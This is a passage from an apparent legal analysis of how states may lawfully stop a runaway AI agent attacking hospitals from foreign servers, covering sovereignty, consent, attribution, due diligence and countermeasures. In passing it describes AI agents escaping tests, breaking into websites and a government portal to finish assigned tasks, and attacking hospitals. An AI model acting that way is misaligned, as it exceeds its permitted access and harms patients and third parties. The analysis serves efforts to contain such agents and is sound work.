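France and the African Union take the strictest position. France regards any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state as a breach. The African Union (2024), speaking for 55 states, holds that any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. It also rejects enforcement on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity originating there, which is what an injured state would want to do about an agent. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) also lists Iran and Switzerland as holding this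 position, although *Scenario 01*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, describes Switzerland as partly following the more permissive view.

Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, makes the best case for the strict position. A foreign aircraft that flies over a country without permission breaches its sovereignty even if it damages nothing, and the United States took this position on a Chinese balloon in 2023. Terry argues that the same general rule applies to computers until states agree on an exception. Copying data is also an exercise of public power, since police in the country where the server is located would often need a court order to do it. The African Union argues that it would be unfair to let states enter each other's servers as long as they did little harm, because only technically powerful states could use the permission.

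The strict position is hard to reconcile with what its supporters do. *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty* (Kenny, 2021) describes three operations in which France took part, apparently without the consent of the countries affected. The closest to disabling an AI agent was the 2019 operation against Retadup, a self-spreading malicious program. French police imitated the server that controlled it and, when infected computers made contact, sent them a modified version that disabled the malware. The operation reached 850,000 computers in 140 countries. In 2020, French police copied data from more than 60,000 encrypted phones in at least 120 countries. In 2021, France joined seven other countries in disabling the Emotet malware, an operation that affected machines in more than 90 countries.

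Kenny mentions no protest from any of those countries. Their silence is weak evidence that the operations were lawful, since some governments may not have known about them and others may have been glad to have the malware removed. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, points out that breaking a rule does not abolish it. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, a customary rule weakens when states claim a right to do what it forbids, but states that intrude on foreign networks usually deny having done so.

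Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Japan accept that sovereignty is a binding rule but do not treat every intrusion as a breach. They broadly follow the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential but non-binding restatement of the law by independent experts. They consider whether an operation causes physical damage or a sufficient loss of functionality, or interferes with government functions such as collecting taxes or running elections. Germany says that "negligible physical effects" and functional impairments below a certain threshold do not breach sovereignty by themselves.

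The best argument for this position is that states might follow it. Kenny cites a count of 23 states that show evidence of offensive cyber capabilities, many of which keep a presence on foreign networks to gather intelligence. Under the strict view, those states would be continuously breaching each other's sovereignty, and a prohibition that capable states ignore every day gives weaker ones little protection. But the threshold is unsettled, and the Tallinn experts could not agree on how much loss of functionality violates sovereignty.

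Britain says sovereignty is a principle behind other rules and does not itself prohibit any cyber operation. On this view, an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaches a more specific rule, such as the ban on intervention or force. Goldsmith and Loomis offer the best defence of this view, although they write about US policy. Customary law needs consistent practice that states accept as law, and they find that the Tallinn experts hardly examined practice. A remark in a 1928 arbitration over who owned a small Pacific island was the only authority that came close to supporting the claim that a state may not interfere with data needed for government functions. They would also answer Terry's aircraft example by saying that airspace has its own rules. A spy who slips across a border does not automatically breach international law, so sovereignty alone cannot determine which crossings are forbidden.

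Few states share Britain's view that sovereignty is not a rule in itself. When NATO adopted a doctrine in 2020 that treats it as one, Britain had to enter a reservation. This position makes it harder for Britain to complain about intrusions into its own networks. Kenny notes that in 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of flagrantly violating international law without making clear which rule Russia had broken. The United States has been vaguer about its position. Opinio Juris places it among the states that judge an intrusion by its effects, but Kurosaki thinks it has deliberately avoided committing itself.

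AI may push more states towards the strict view. Copying a model's weights does not damage the server they are stored on, so a test based on damage would not protect one of a country's most valuable assets. Kurosaki expects this to lead the leading AI powers to favour a rule against all unauthorised access, and thinks customary law is already moving that way. Kurosaki may be right about the direction, but custom also depends on what the most capable states do, and they have not stopped entering foreign networks. For now, a government that enters a foreign server should expect many states to call it a breach and have a justification ready.

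### Copying logs, deleting the agent or disabling the server

The disagreement matters more for some acts than for others.

| Act by a foreign state | Any unauthorised access is a breach | Only certain effects are a breach | Sovereignty is no separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the agent's logs | Breach | Probably no breach, unless police are gathering evidence | No breach, unless police are gathering evidence |
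| Deleting the agent's running process | Breach | Uncertain, but probably below the threshold if the server still works and the operator can restart the agent | Probably no breach, because stopping an attack is rarely coercive |
| Disabling the whole server | Breach | Breach if the loss is permanent or the host must repair the machine; disputed if it is brief | Breach only if it is coercive, for example by depriving the state of control over essential services |

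Whether copying logs from a foreign server breaches international law can depend on who does it. Most Tallinn experts thought that remote spying does not in itself breach sovereignty, so an intelligence service might lawfully copy a file that a detective could not. The restriction on police probably applies even on the British view, since Britain accepts prohibitions with a clear basis in international law and the ban on policing in another state's territory is well established.

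Deleting a running process is the hardest case. The agent loses functionality in one sense, but the server is intact and the operator can restart the agent. Erasing the only copy of an expensive model would be much more serious. How the command is delivered probably makes little difference. In the Retadup operation, infected computers contacted a server in France, but its reply still changed how machines abroad behaved. The FBI avoided this problem with PlugX by sending its command only to US addresses.

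Disabling a whole server affects everyone else who uses it. If one user is a tax office of the state where the server is located, the operation may breach that state's sovereignty by interfering with a government function, even if it damages nothing. Schmitt considers the law unsettled when the data belongs to a foreign government, as when Estonia stores official records in Luxembourg. The African Union adds that a state may breach a third country's sovereignty if the operation causes systems there to stop working. Even Britain might object if the server supported hospitals, because Braverman cited disabling hospital computers as an example of conduct that could be unlawful intervention.

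An automated defence would have difficulty making these distinctions. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, warns that lawful automatic hack-backs would require complex legal and factual judgements. At a minimum, the system would need to identify which country the server is in and who else depends on it.

### Who can consent?

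The simplest way to avoid a breach is to get the consent of the state where the server is located. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, valid consent makes an act lawful towards the state that gave it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A state could therefore allow foreign officials to pause an agent but not to read other customers' files. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the state must actually express its consent, so an injured state cannot assume that a reasonable government would have agreed if it had been reached.

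The person who agrees must also have authority to speak for the state on the matter. A justice or interior minister probably does, and a police chief may if national law grants it. A technician at the national computer emergency response team, who is often the easiest person to reach, probably does not.

A host company's permission is not enough under international law, because only the state can let another state exercise public authority on its territory. The company's permission still helps under domestic hacking law, but having the company remove the agent is usually better. A company that does so voluntarily is managing its own machines, and no foreign official has acted in the country.

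Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, is a limited exception. It lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. A host could perhaps hand over its own connection records this way, but it may have no right to disclose a customer's files, and the article does not cover deleting or disabling anything. Terry says China and Russia rejected the convention because they saw the article as a violation of sovereignty.

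Governments usually help each other by acting within their own territory on another's behalf. Members of the Budapest Convention must run a 24/7 contact point, which can arrange for a hosting provider to preserve data quickly. Obtaining the data normally requires mutual legal assistance, in which one country's justice ministry sends a formal request to another's and local officials carry it out under their own law. This often takes months. The process was designed mainly for collecting evidence, so it may not cover a request to stop an agent immediately.

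The UN has a separate directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, but it is still developing. At a July 2026 meeting, a delegate proposed discussing its "continued operationalization", according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The directory also helps only if its contacts respond faster than Services Australia responded to OpenAI's email.

Countries that host many data centres could agree in advance to provide some help. A short agreement could name the officials who may consent, allow the injured state to pause an agent but not delete it, and require immediate notice. Such an agreement would be more useful in an emergency than another general statement about sovereignty, and governments would not have to settle their legal disagreement first.

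### Unfriendly but lawful measures

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaches no legal obligation. A state can use it whether or not anyone else has broken the law. Braverman's examples include economic sanctions, restrictions on movement and exclusion from international groups. A government could also expel diplomats or stop buying services from the company that runs the agent. It must still check its treaties, because a sanction that breaches a trade agreement is not retorsion.

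These measures put pressure on people, so they do little against an agent whose operator is absent. Blocking the agent's traffic is more useful, and a government with the necessary domestic powers can order network companies on its own territory to refuse connections from particular servers without accessing any system abroad. The main telecommunications treaty also allows members to suspend international traffic if they notify the others. The block may cut off innocent customers of the same host, but only from networks in the country that imposes it.

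### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
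- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from bad actors.

The first aim comes closest to covering the disabling of a runaway agent, but it does not specify who may step in or where. The announcement would not let one state act on another's territory, and a G20 political declaration would not ordinarily change the law on sovereignty. Faster incident reports could still help, because a government can consent to outside intervention only if it knows about the emergency.

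A stronger version would be difficult to negotiate. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all G20 members endorsed a light-touch American approach in September. China would also be unlikely to accept a general right to enter foreign servers, since it promoted respect for "digital sovereignty" in a July position paper (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). Britain has put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. Britain would do well to include emergency contacts and a standard form of consent in any agreement, which could save hours without asking any country to give up control of its territory.

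### What Country C may do about the servers in Country B

In the first hour, Country C should ask Country B to have its police stop the agent, and to have a minister consent to Country C stopping it if the police cannot. The request should list the 40 servers and the exact steps Country C wants to take. A narrow request is easier to approve quickly, and a written answer will prevent later arguments about what Country B allowed.

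While it waits, Country C can have its own network companies block traffic between those servers and the hospitals without Country B's permission. The block might fail if the agent switched to a relay elsewhere.

If Country B has not answered by the fifth hour, Country C's least intrusive step would be to enter one server and copy only the key to the patient records. If remote access breaches sovereignty only when it has certain effects, this is probably lawful, since every program keeps running and the purpose is to treat patients. Country C would strengthen that argument by using its cyber security agency instead of detectives with a warrant. But if Country B belongs to the African Union, it has already declared that any such access is unlawful, and Country C should expect a protest.

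Pausing the agent is legally riskier, and switching off all 40 servers is much riskier because it would also affect the 3,000 other customers. Country C would also find it hard to argue that its own entry was too minor to be a breach if it has publicly said that any unauthorised access breaches sovereignty.

Country C would therefore be unwise to rely only on the argument that it did not breach international law. It would also need a justification, either the plea of necessity or, if some state has broken international law in connection with the agent, a countermeasure.

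## Is a state answerable for an agent that a private company runs from its territory?

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make a wrongdoing state comply with its obligations, so Country C can take one only if some state has done wrong. The agent in the hospital case belongs to a private company, and a company's conduct does not ordinarily count as its government's.

A state can become answerable in two ways. If the government is closely enough involved in running the agent, the agent's acts are attributed to the state and count as its own. Otherwise, the state may still have breached its duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states coming from its territory. In that case it answers for its own failure to act, not for what the agent did. The International Law Commission (2001) confirms in its commentary that an omission can be an internationally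 wrongful act.

### When an agent's acts count as the state's own

Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility makes a state responsible for whatever its organs do in an official capacity, whether the organ is an army or a town council. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the *Caire* case (1929), Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from a Frenchman, then took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible for the killing because the officers had used their uniforms and barracks, even if they had acted against orders.

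Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), relays an example from the Tallinn Manual. A government gives a company legal authority to protect official networks by passive means only, and the company hacks back at an attacker. The state is still responsible for the hacking because the company was doing the job the state had given it.

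Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained, equipped and supplied the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The International Court of Justice held that this did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. That would have required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses happened, and the contras could have committed them without US control. But the Court held the United States responsible for mines that people in its pay laid near Nicaraguan ports on the instructions of a US agency.

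The Court confirmed this test in 2007, in a case about genocide in Bosnia. It rejected a looser test of "overall control", which a war crimes tribunal had applied to organised armed groups.

Under Article 11, a state answers for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own, but not for conduct it merely approves of. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the Court treated it as an act of Iran from then on.

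| Article | A government's own agent that exceeds its instructions | A contractor's agent | A purely commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7: state organs | Attributable, because officials put it to work for an official purpose | Not attributable, unless the contractor depends completely on the state | Not attributable |
| 5: governmental authority | Not needed | Attributable if the contractor has public powers by law and was using the agent to exercise them | Not attributable |
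| 8: instructions, direction or control | Not needed | Attributable if the state ordered or controlled the operation and the agent's act was incidental to it | Not attributable, even if the state owns or licenses the company |
| 11: adoption | Not needed | Attributable if the state adopts the act | Attributable if the state adopts the act |

The contractor's agent is the hardest to classify. In another of the Tallinn Manual's examples, a state authorises a company to attack one country's industrial control systems, and the malware spreads to a third country. The state is responsible for that damage too, but not for damage the company causes by using the malware against a target of its own choosing. By the same reasoning, if a contractor's agent broke into a hospital's computers to use them as a relay for a government operation, the state would probably be responsible, because the break-in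 served the operation.

A commercial agent would rarely meet any of these tests. When the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model, it influenced what the company sold but did not direct the company's agents. A power to shut agents down would not change this, because the Tallinn experts describe effective control as including the ability to cause an operation's activities as well as to stop them, and a kill switch gives a government only the ability to stop them. Regulating AI companies therefore would not make governments responsible for everything those companies' agents do.

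### Does autonomy break the link to the state?

All these rules assume that people act and that a state is responsible for what some of them do. An AI agent may take a step that no person chose or expected, so there may be no human conduct to attribute to the state.

Haataja thinks autonomy makes no difference to the law, because people still set the goal. Mayhem, for example, won a US defence research agency's 2016 competition for automated hacking systems. It chose on its own which weaknesses to repair, and its choices often surprised its developers. But they had set it the goal of defending its own server and attacking others, so Haataja treats it as their tool. On this view, autonomy changes how people control a system but does not end their control.

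Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, is more hesitant to treat attribution as automatic. State responsibility requires human conduct that contributed to the breach, and an operator who cannot influence what a system does may not have contributed to it. Boutin therefore looks further up the chain of command. If an air defence system fires automatically, for instance, the relevant conduct is the decision to switch it on and the limits that officials set for it.

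The two therefore agree that a government answers for its own agent and differ mainly over whose conduct makes it answerable. The difference could matter when a contractor alone decides to deploy the agent. If that decision is what counts, a general contract with the government may not be enough to make the state answerable for the result.

The incidents of 2026 fit Haataja's account quite well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one in the Medicare portal were still pursuing tasks OpenAI had given them. If a government had been running any of these agents, it could not have escaped responsibility by saying it never asked for a break-in. Boutin's account works better for an agent that abandons its task altogether, because the decision to deploy it is still a human act whatever goal it later pursues.

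Boutin accepts that the link to people might become too weak if a future AI could develop beyond human control. A lawyer could then treat the AI itself as acting under the state's direction or control, but Boutin is wary of this because it implies that an AI system is an independent agent in law. Haataja concludes that even if a state gave software legal personality, perhaps to avoid blame, the link to the people who created it would still be enough.

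Marques, a researcher in law and cyber security, would put more weight on foreseeability, holding a state that deploys an AI system without adequate testing responsible for harm it could reasonably have expected. On this view, only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation by outsiders might relieve the state of responsibility. Foreseeability is a sensible way to judge carelessness, but it is not part of the test for attribution. Under the Articles, fault matters only if the obligation requires it, and a breach of sovereignty does not require intent. A government whose agent disabled a foreign hospital's computers could therefore be responsible even if it had tested the agent carefully.

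### How much proof does a state need?

The Articles do not set a standard of proof. According to CCDCOE, the standard for a state deciding how to respond is reasonableness. Whether the evidence is enough depends on its reliability, quantity, directness and detail, and on the importance of the right at stake. Australia has said that it will attribute unlawful cyber activities at its sole discretion. But a reasonable mistake is not always excused, and a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state itself commits a wrongful act.

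States generally agree that an accuser should be able to substantiate its claim, but not that it must publish the evidence. CCDCOE lists Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Israel and Britain among those that deny a duty to publish. One obvious reason is that publication can expose intelligence sources. With an AI agent, secrecy would make an accusation especially hard for other states to check, because the best evidence is often the operator's or developer's records, which may be in the accused country.

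A court would probably demand more. In the Bosnia case, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. In *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Mikanagi and Mačák expect claims about cyber operations to reach an international tribunal eventually. They examine the published US evidence against Park Jin Hyok, an alleged North Korean hacker, under international law. A case like this needs proof that the person took part in the attack and separate proof that the person was linked to a government.

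Governments sometimes trace a cyber operation to a group without attributing it to a state. When Finland's security service reported on cyber-espionage against the Finnish parliament, it named the hacking group APT31 but not China, as EU Cyber Direct notes.

In the hospital case, Country C is unlikely to find evidence that any government controlled the company, and probably none exists. A failure of due diligence is easier to prove because it depends mainly on what the territorial state knew and did. Country C can create much of that evidence by sending a detailed warning and recording when it arrived.

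### From smelter fumes to computer networks

The duty grew out of a dispute over air pollution. A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, in Canada, released sulphur dioxide that damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. *Trail Smelter* is helpful here because the polluter was a private company and nobody meant to hurt the farmers. But it is a weaker precedent than it looks because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for proven damage.

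The International Court of Justice stated the duty much more broadly in *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it gave no warning. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. It also held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty by later sweeping the channel for mines without consent.

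That judgment matters for AI agents because the injured state did not have to identify the attacker, and the Court was willing to infer from the circumstances what Albania knew. The Court allowed this inference because a state's control over its territory can make direct proof hard for others to get, but it refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens there.

The UN General Assembly applied a similar idea to computers in 2000, when it urged states to eliminate safe havens for people who criminally misuse information technology. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) restated due diligence as a binding rule for cyber operations. Under this rule, a state must not let its territory, or systems under its government's control, be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them.

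### What a state must know and do

CCDCOE's *Due diligence* treats the duty as one of conduct, meaning a state must make a reasonable effort but does not have to succeed. Four elements of the duty are likely to cause the most argument over an AI agent.

A state is answerable only if it knew about the harmful activity or should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Australia refers only to a state that is "aware", while Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic include a state that should have been. None of these three expects a government to monitor every network all the time.

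A government does not automatically know what a company knows. OpenAI itself did not notice the Medicare breach until its later review, so it would be hard to argue that the US government should have stopped the agent in June. Laws that require companies to report incidents would give the government more knowledge and therefore more legal exposure. That might tempt a government to avoid such laws, although constructive knowledge (what it should have known) limits how much ignorance would protect it.

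**Serious harm.** Denmark requires significant harm, not just inconvenience or minor disruption. The Czech Republic accepts that serious harm need not be physical and gives the example of attacks with serious consequences for medical facilities. The activity must also affect another state's legal rights. Most states would consider disabling hospitals serious enough, but reading a few government files, as the agent in the Medicare portal did, might not qualify.

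**Capacity.** The African Union limits the duty to measures feasible within the state's capacity and means, and stresses that developing countries may lack money and technical expertise. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical abilities to respond to something it failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew. Austria is stricter and thinks every state must maintain minimum technical infrastructure and capacity.

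A gap in domestic law is a much weaker excuse than a lack of money. Under Article 32 of the Articles, a state cannot justify a breach by citing its own law. A rich country with many AI companies could not defend itself simply by saying that its legislature had never given anyone the power to stop a runaway agent.

The reasonable steps a state must take depend on the situation, but Austria considers that a state must at least inform the victim. The steps must also respect human rights, so a government could not justify searching every customer's files merely because one customer's agent was dangerous.

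### Which states accept the duty in cyberspace?

CCDCOE names twelve states that regard due diligence as binding in cyberspace: Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark and the African Union have taken similar positions. About 70 states accept the duty if the African Union's members are counted.

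Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand treat due diligence as a voluntary norm of responsible behaviour, and Argentina told a UN working group in 2020 that no such obligation exists for cyber security. CCDCOE lists the United States neither with these states nor with those that consider due diligence binding, which is awkward because many leading AI developers are based there.

States' wording is sometimes closer than these groupings suggest. Australia says that a state aware of a wrongful act from its territory "should take reasonable steps" if it can end the harm, and Canada says that a state with such knowledge "is expected" to take them. China says that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for activities that undermine "national security or interests", and "interests" could cover far more than another state's legal rights.

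Britain argues that states have described due diligence as a non-binding norm, so there cannot yet be enough state practice to make it a customary rule for cyberspace (Cyber Policy Portal). New Zealand is also "not yet convinced" that a specific cyber obligation has emerged (Cyber Policy Portal). Kenny (2023) argues that due diligence belongs to particular rules, such as those on the environment, and cannot generate duties for every area of activity.

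The reply is that *Corfu Channel* did not limit the duty to mines or ships, so it applies in cyberspace unless there is an exception. States can also include a binding duty in a list of voluntary norms without weakening it, and the UN's list includes one such duty, respect for human rights. This seems persuasive for the basic duty to stop a serious attack that a government knows about. It is less persuasive for the more detailed duties that some states have added, because few governments have accused another state of breaching them.

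Israel's objection is more practical. According to its statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a state usually controls or oversees the harmful activity, for example by regulating a power plant. Israel thinks the comparison fails because cyberspace is mostly private. But the Trail smelter was private too, and an AI agent may be easier to oversee than an ordinary hacker, because a large developer has offices, data centres and a government that can regulate it. Israel's argument is strongest for downloaded models on rented machines, which a government may have no practical way to supervise.

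### Does the duty cover AI agents?

The duty to stop a known attack should apply even if a runaway agent harms people without anyone wanting it to, although the published positions mostly discuss hackers and other malicious activity. The wording in *Corfu Channel* covers acts contrary to other states' rights and does not mention motive. In *Trail Smelter*, the harm was an unwanted by-product of an ordinary business.

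The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, goes further. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, it says that states "arguably" have a duty of care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and protect foreign companies and individuals as well as states.

This extends the traditional duty in two ways. It would require governments to act before any particular attack, whereas CCDCOE denies that due diligence includes a general duty of prevention. It would also protect private victims whose own state's rights may not have been affected. Costa Rica's position offers some support, because it recognises a separate duty to prevent significant cross-border harm to people and property, including non-physical harm, but few other states have gone that far.

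The Partnership also sees a gap in accountability, since states usually answer for foreseeable harm and agents can behave unpredictably. That gap has narrowed since the incidents of 2026, because a government can no longer plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent escaping a test or breaking into a website to finish a task. Knowing that agents sometimes escape may support a duty to regulate, but a duty to intervene requires more specific knowledge, such as that an agent is currently attacking a hospital.

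Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive an obligation to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the right to life. Under the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious and irreversible harm. They combine this with states' duty under the right to life to take active steps to protect people, and conclude that states must act to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

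Both stages of the argument have weaknesses. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle, so a state could accept the principle but deny that it requires any particular AI law. The right to life is better established, but human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee, whose comments are influential but not binding, said in 2018 that states must also regulate activities at home that have a direct and foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad.

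Even if the argument succeeds, it would do little to help a hospital under attack. It concerns extinction, which few runaway agents threaten, and its remedy is regulation, which takes years. It would also be hard to say when a state without an adequate AI law was first in breach. The right to life may be more useful on its own, because patients could die if surgery stops, and a government that the hospitals have warned can foresee those deaths.

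Another option is strict liability, under which a state would have to pay for damage even if it had been careful. Boutin raises this for military AI and notes that it would require new rules. Strict liability would help victims recover their losses, but states have shown little willingness to accept it for the conduct of private companies.

### What Country A and Country B must do, and by when

The requests for help and the logs that Country C sends both governments in the first hour can also serve as its warning, if they include the time when surgery will have to stop. Country C should choose the recipients carefully, because a state could argue that a message sent to a public inbox, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach was, did not give it knowledge. A telephone call to the foreign ministry, followed by a written message to the national cyber contact point, would make that argument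 much weaker.

Country B's duty is the clearer of the two because the attack comes from servers on its territory. Once warned, it should call the host, start whatever police or court procedure its law provides, and tell Country C what it is doing. It may spend a little time checking the logs, since a false report could be an attempt to shut down an innocent company. It does not have to switch off all 40 servers immediately if a less drastic step might protect the other 3,000 customers.

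Country A's position depends partly on where the model runs. If a developer in Country A serves the model over the internet, the agent's decisions come from a data centre there, and Country A can hardly deny that someone is using its territory. If the whole agent runs in Country B, Country A could argue that nothing harmful is leaving its territory. The African Union and the Czech Republic would probably reject that argument, because they extend the duty to activity under a state's jurisdiction, and the company is based in Country A. Austria's wording favours Country A more, because it focuses on infrastructure located in the state.

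If Country A has a duty, it should use whatever legal powers it has over the company and the developer. The two governments' duties are separate, so neither can excuse itself by saying the other was better placed to act.

No court has set a deadline in hours. The clearest breach would be an outright refusal. Austria gives the example of a state that learns that a criminal group is encrypting a foreign ministry's files, rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria considers that state in breach even though the victim cannot prove who is behind the attack. The hospital case is very similar.

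Silence is harder to judge, but *Corfu Channel* offers some guidance. Albanian lookouts reported the approaching British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the Court considered that enough time to warn them. Calling a host takes no longer than sending a warning, though stopping an agent does. If Country B received good evidence in the first hour and had not contacted the host by the third or fourth, Country C could argue strongly that Country B was already in breach. Country A might reasonably need longer to find the company's staff, but it would not need longer to call a developer whose name and telephone number were in the warning.

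Country C's claim would be weaker if either government had publicly denied that the duty is binding, and weaker still if Country C had done so itself. The claim would fail against a government that made a reasonable effort. For example, if Country B's police reach the data centre in the fourth hour but cannot find the agent's programs before surgery stops, Country B has met its obligation. If Country A has also done what it reasonably could, neither state has committed a wrong, and Country C has no grounds for a countermeasure against either.

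## When may a state disable an agent as a countermeasure?

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make a wrongdoing state comply. It can concern almost any obligation between the two states. The International Law Commission gives the example of a 1970s dispute over air routes. France refused to let a US airline switch aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded with an order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The order would ordinarily have breached the two countries' aviation agreement, but an arbitration tribunal accepted it as a lawful countermeasure in 1978.

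A state that enters a foreign server to disable an agent sets aside its duty to respect the other state's sovereignty. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, finds that no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, though one may have done so in secret. Lawyers therefore have to rely on the general rules and on what governments say. By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and most of them recognise that an injured state may take countermeasures. China, Cuba, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and the African Union do not mention countermeasures. Brazil questions whether all of the International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures reflect existing customary law.

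### The conditions

The conditions come from Articles 49 to 53 of the Articles on State Responsibility. A government would meet them in roughly this order:

1. Another state has committed an internationally wrongful act against the state that now wants to respond (Article 49).
2. The injured state has called on the wrongdoer to stop and to repair the harm (Article 52).
3. It has also given notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offered to negotiate, unless it must act urgently to preserve its rights (Article 52).
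4. The measure targets the wrongdoing state, and its purpose is to induce that state to comply (Article 49).
5. The measure is temporary and, as far as possible, reversible (Article 49).
6. It is proportionate (Article 51) and leaves certain obligations untouched, including the ban on force (Article 50).
7. The injured state ends it as soon as the wrongdoer has complied (Article 53).

Under Article 22, an act that meets these conditions is not wrongful towards the state it targets, but only while it meets them.

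A state may take countermeasures only after another state has committed a wrongful act. It cannot take them because it expects another government to ignore a warning, however likely that seems. When the agent belongs to a private company, the wrongful act will nearly always be a government's failure to exercise due diligence. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 06*, which analyses countermeasures against a state that lets others use its territory for cyber operations, treats due diligence as binding on every state. States that regard it as a voluntary norm, such as Britain, would struggle to justify a countermeasure against a government that had merely failed to stop an agent.

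The reversibility condition favours pausing an agent over deleting it. The International Law Commission says that a state with a choice of effective measures should pick one that lets it resume its obligations afterwards, and that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. The condition applies only "as far as possible", which allows for effects that a state cannot undo. During the drafting debate, one Commission member objected to this phrase because Article 49 also says that a state may set its obligations aside only "for the time being". With software, officials can often avoid this problem by copying the agent, its memory and its settings before removing it from a server, so that they can give everything back later.

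Article 50 also protects fundamental human rights and the inviolability of diplomats, embassies and their archives. An injured state therefore probably could not justify switching off a server that it knew a foreign hospital needed, even if the agent was using that server to attack the state's own hospitals.

Once the wrongdoing state complies, the injured state has to end the countermeasure. In practice, it would hand control of a paused agent to the local authorities and remove any tools its own officials had installed.

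### Notice and urgent countermeasures

In urgent cases, Article 52 lets a state skip the notice and the offer to negotiate, but not the call to comply. Stroppa concludes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that even in an emergency a state must first demand an end to the wrongful conduct, although some scholars doubt that customary law requires this.

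The Commission illustrated the exception to the notice requirement with bank accounts. An injured state may freeze a wrongdoing state's money in its own banks without notice, because the wrongdoing state could otherwise withdraw it first. An agent could move at least as fast as money, and pausing it resembles a freeze because it preserves the situation while the governments argue.

Several governments reject a strict duty to give notice of cyber countermeasures. Schmitt cites France, the Netherlands and the United States, which object to giving notice when it would make the measure less likely to succeed, and Britain, which objects when notice could reveal sensitive capabilities. Stroppa also cites the positions of Canada, Israel and Norway on urgent countermeasures.

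These objections are strongest when the target is a hostile intelligence service, which would use the warning to fix the weakness that the injured state planned to exploit. They are less convincing for a runaway agent, whose operator and government may welcome the help. However, an agent with access to the operator's email might read the notice. The injured state should therefore warn the operator about the attack but send details of its planned response only to the operator's government.

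The Commission accepts that a state may send the demand and the notice at the same time, so these steps need not take long. The original warning about the agent probably does not count as the demand, because the government has not yet done anything wrong when it receives the warning. A second message should explain why the government is now in breach, what it must do and by when, and what the injured state will do if it does not comply.

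The demand is a bigger obstacle for automated defences. Schmitt thinks a state might justify acting without notice if an operation threatened critical infrastructure and could be defeated only by exploiting an unpatched software flaw. But Stroppa argues that states must judge urgency case by case, and that a system which responds as soon as it detects an attack would skip the demand. A government could program the system to send a demand first, but nobody would have a chance to comply if it expired within milliseconds.

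### Stopping an agent or changing a government's conduct

Article 49 allows an injured state to take a countermeasure only "in order to induce" the wrongdoing state to comply. Deleting an agent ends the harm whether or not the wrongdoing state changes its behaviour, so an injured state that only deletes the agent may not have taken a countermeasure.

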